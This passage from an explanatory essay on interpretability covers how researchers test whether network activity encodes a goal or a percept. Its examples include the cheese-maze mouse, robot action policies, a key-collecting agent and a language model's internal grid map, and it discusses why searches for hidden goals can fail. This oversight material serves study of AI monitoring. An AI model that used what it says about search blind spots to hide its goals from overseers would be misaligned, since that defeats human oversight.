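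The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, but moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

### Reading and steering robot policies

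Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to the vision-language-action models that control robots. In 2025 Bear Häon and colleagues found patterns of activity in two such models, π0 and OpenVLA, that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. They strengthened these patterns to change how a robot moved, in simulation and on a real arm, without retraining the models.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express another network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers silence selected features while the policy controls a robot, and measure how much its success rate falls. They do this both for features linked to particular events in a task and for features chosen at random, because silencing almost any part of a network might disrupt it.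 In some results, the policy was broadly sensitive to interference, and the event-linked features had no special role.

If silencing a feature stops a robot from picking up a bowl, the robot evidently depends on that feature. But the feature could represent the bowl's position, the aim of picking it up, or part of the movement.

### A percept or a goal

The cheese channels could likewise hold either a percept, a record of where the cheese is, or a goal, a record of where to go. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. Their edits resemble the swap test for a represented goal, because changing one internal state makes the mouse navigate competently to a different place.

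But an engineer could redirect the office robot in much the same way by adding a constant to its left light reading. The robot would turn left and drive competently in a new direction, even though it has no stored goal to edit. Successful redirection is therefore not enough to show that an edit changed a goal. A representation of a goal should change when the system pursues something else in the same scene, whereas a percept should change only with the scene.

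In some of their experiments, Mini and colleagues added a "cheese vector" to the network or subtracted it. This vector is the difference that the cheese makes to the whole layer's activity.

| Intervention | Expected if the activity is a percept | Expected if it is a goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a square near the usual route to the corner | The mouse often goes there | The mouse goes there | It often goes there |
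| Mark a square far from that route | The mouse often ignores it, as it does distant cheese | The mouse goes there | It often ignores it |
| Add the cheese vector | Little change, since the cheese is already visible | Stronger pursuit of cheese | No change |
| Subtract the cheese vector | The mouse behaves as if there were no cheese | The mouse loses interest in the cheese | It usually behaves as if there were no cheese |

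The results of marking distant squares and adding the cheese vector both favour the percept interpretation, but neither is conclusive. The edits might be too weak to work at a distance, and the mouse might already have been pursuing cheese as strongly as it could before the vector was added. Subtracting the vector provides weak evidence either way, because a mouse that can't see the cheese and a mouse that doesn't want it would take the same path. However, a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This is evidence against the vector encoding a general desire for cheese, but not against it encoding an instruction to go to a particular square.

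A better experiment would use mazes in which the mouse ignores the cheese. If the channels still mark the cheese while the mouse heads for the corner, they represent something the mouse perceives. If they mark the corner instead, they more likely represent a goal.

Robots that follow instructions allow an even clearer test. Suppose a robot sees a cup and a plate, and an engineer asks for the cup in one run and the plate in another. Activity that marks the cup in both runs is a percept, while activity that marks whichever object the robot is about to fetch could be a goal. The engineer could then edit only the possible goal activity, leaving the image and the instruction unchanged. The evidence for a represented goal is strong if the robot then fetches the other object from various starting positions and around new obstacles, while probes show that it still registers both objects correctly.

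A network that collects keys comes closer to passing such a test. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes a network that learned to collect blue, green and red keys in that order before reaching a gem. In a maze where it could go straight to any of them, the network took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. When the researcher kept the maze the same but added 4.8 to every number in one layer, the network took the green key first 94 per cent of the time and still navigated well.

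The thesis suggests that this happens because the added constant mimics a later stage of the game. The layer's activity is strongly negative early on and rises as the network collects keys. The network might therefore go for the green key because its activity indicates that it already has the blue one. In that case, the edit would make the network perceive the game incorrectly but leave its rule, "collect the next key", unchanged. Testing this would require checking whether the network still registers the blue key as uncollected after the edit. The edit also creates activity unlike anything in normal play, so it may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose.

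Researchers can also vary whether an object is useful. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) uses Crafter, a game where the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. The paper adds a diamond to the scene, with or without the pickaxe, and records how the network's estimate of future reward changes. If the estimate rises in both cases, the network is reacting to the sight of a diamond. If it rises only when the player has the pickaxe, the network has learned something about how to obtain one. This tests the reward estimate, which may differ from what the policy pursues, but researchers could apply the same comparison to activity that affects the policy's actions.

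### When a search finds no goal

Unlike a search of the office robot's three rules, a search of a large network can miss a goal, for several reasons.

Researchers may miss a goal by looking in the wrong layer. In the key-collecting network, a probe identified the current target 20 per cent of the time in the first layer, 99.3 per cent in the third, and 20 per cent again in the last layer examined. Researchers may also look for the information in the wrong form. The network used the same channels for every key and distinguished the keys by the level of activity, so a search for a separate "blue key" channel would have failed. Sparse autoencoders did not separate the keys either.

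Researchers may also look for the wrong thing. Someone who searched the office robot's trained network for the position of the dock would find nothing and might conclude that the robot pursued no outcome, although it reliably heads for the brightest light. Even a partly successful search can be incomplete. For example, some ways of detecting buzzsaws and cheese went undiscovered.

A failed search for a goal is stronger evidence that a network has none if the search usually finds goals that exist. Suppose an overseer initially puts the probability of a stored goal at 50 per cent, and the search detects 60 per cent of such goals with no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. With a search that detects 95 per cent of goals, it would fall to about 5 per cent. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by building networks with known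 goals and counting how many the search finds, though goals that arise in ordinary training might be harder to detect.

### Combining behaviour with internal activity

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to tell whether a system that takes a wrong turn has the wrong goal or wrong information. They studied OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved towards a goal in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model reasons in writing before each move, so it is not a reactive controller, but the method could apply to one.

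The evidence that the model was heading for the goal was mixed. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, as expected if it was. But when the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. In grids 11 squares wide, a linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of the squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 75.7 per cent, so a researcher who used only linear probes would have missed much of the map. The neural network probe usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions.

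Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. These mistakes look more like the result of wrong information than of a failure to pursue the goal. But some of these moves must have been right on the map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Overall, the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did, probably because the map was blurred.

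It is also unclear whether the model used the information the probes found. When the researchers altered activity in one layer at the positions they had probed, the model's moves didn't change. They could change its moves only by altering every layer at once at certain other positions in the text. The maps are therefore useful evidence of what the model registers, but they don't yet explain how it chooses its moves.

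In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (October 2026), Kutscher, Keller and colleagues compared how well brain activity and behaviour predict turns in fruit flies, using earlier recordings of nine flies walking on a ball in the dark with no task or reward. Activity in one small brain region predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later with 66.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.5 per cent for the fly's own movements over the same period and 50 per cent for guessing.

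Kutscher and colleagues then trained simulated flies with 20 different internal rewards, such as rewards for novelty or for reducing uncertainty, and looked for those that matched real flies on both measures. With nine of the rewards, the simulated flies never turned or turned only one way in at least some runs. With another, their movements predicted turns with 92.2 per cent accuracy, which is far too regular for a real fly. DIAYN, which rewards a system for learning several distinct ways of behaving, gave the best overall match. The internal activity of the flies trained with it predicted turns with 82.1 per cent accuracy, and their movements did so with 74.7 per cent accuracy. Both figures are higher than in real flies, but the ratio between them is about the same.

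Some other methods matched the flies' average preference for left or right but not the differences between individual flies, so average behaviour alone would have favoured those methods. Even the combined evidence doesn't show that a fly decides on a turn ten seconds ahead. Each DIAYN fly keeps one way of behaving for a whole run, and Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the predictive activity reflects a lasting strategy like this rather than individual movements. An observer could partly predict the turns of a fly with a steady tendency to turn left, even if the fly had planned none of them.

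An overseer who combines the two kinds of evidence may choose a different repair. When the office robot's trained network drives to the window, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it needs more training or a better sensor. If a probe can distinguish the lamp from the window in the network's activity, the network already has the information and more training could help. If no probe can, engineers should check the sensor readings directly, which is easy with so few inputs.
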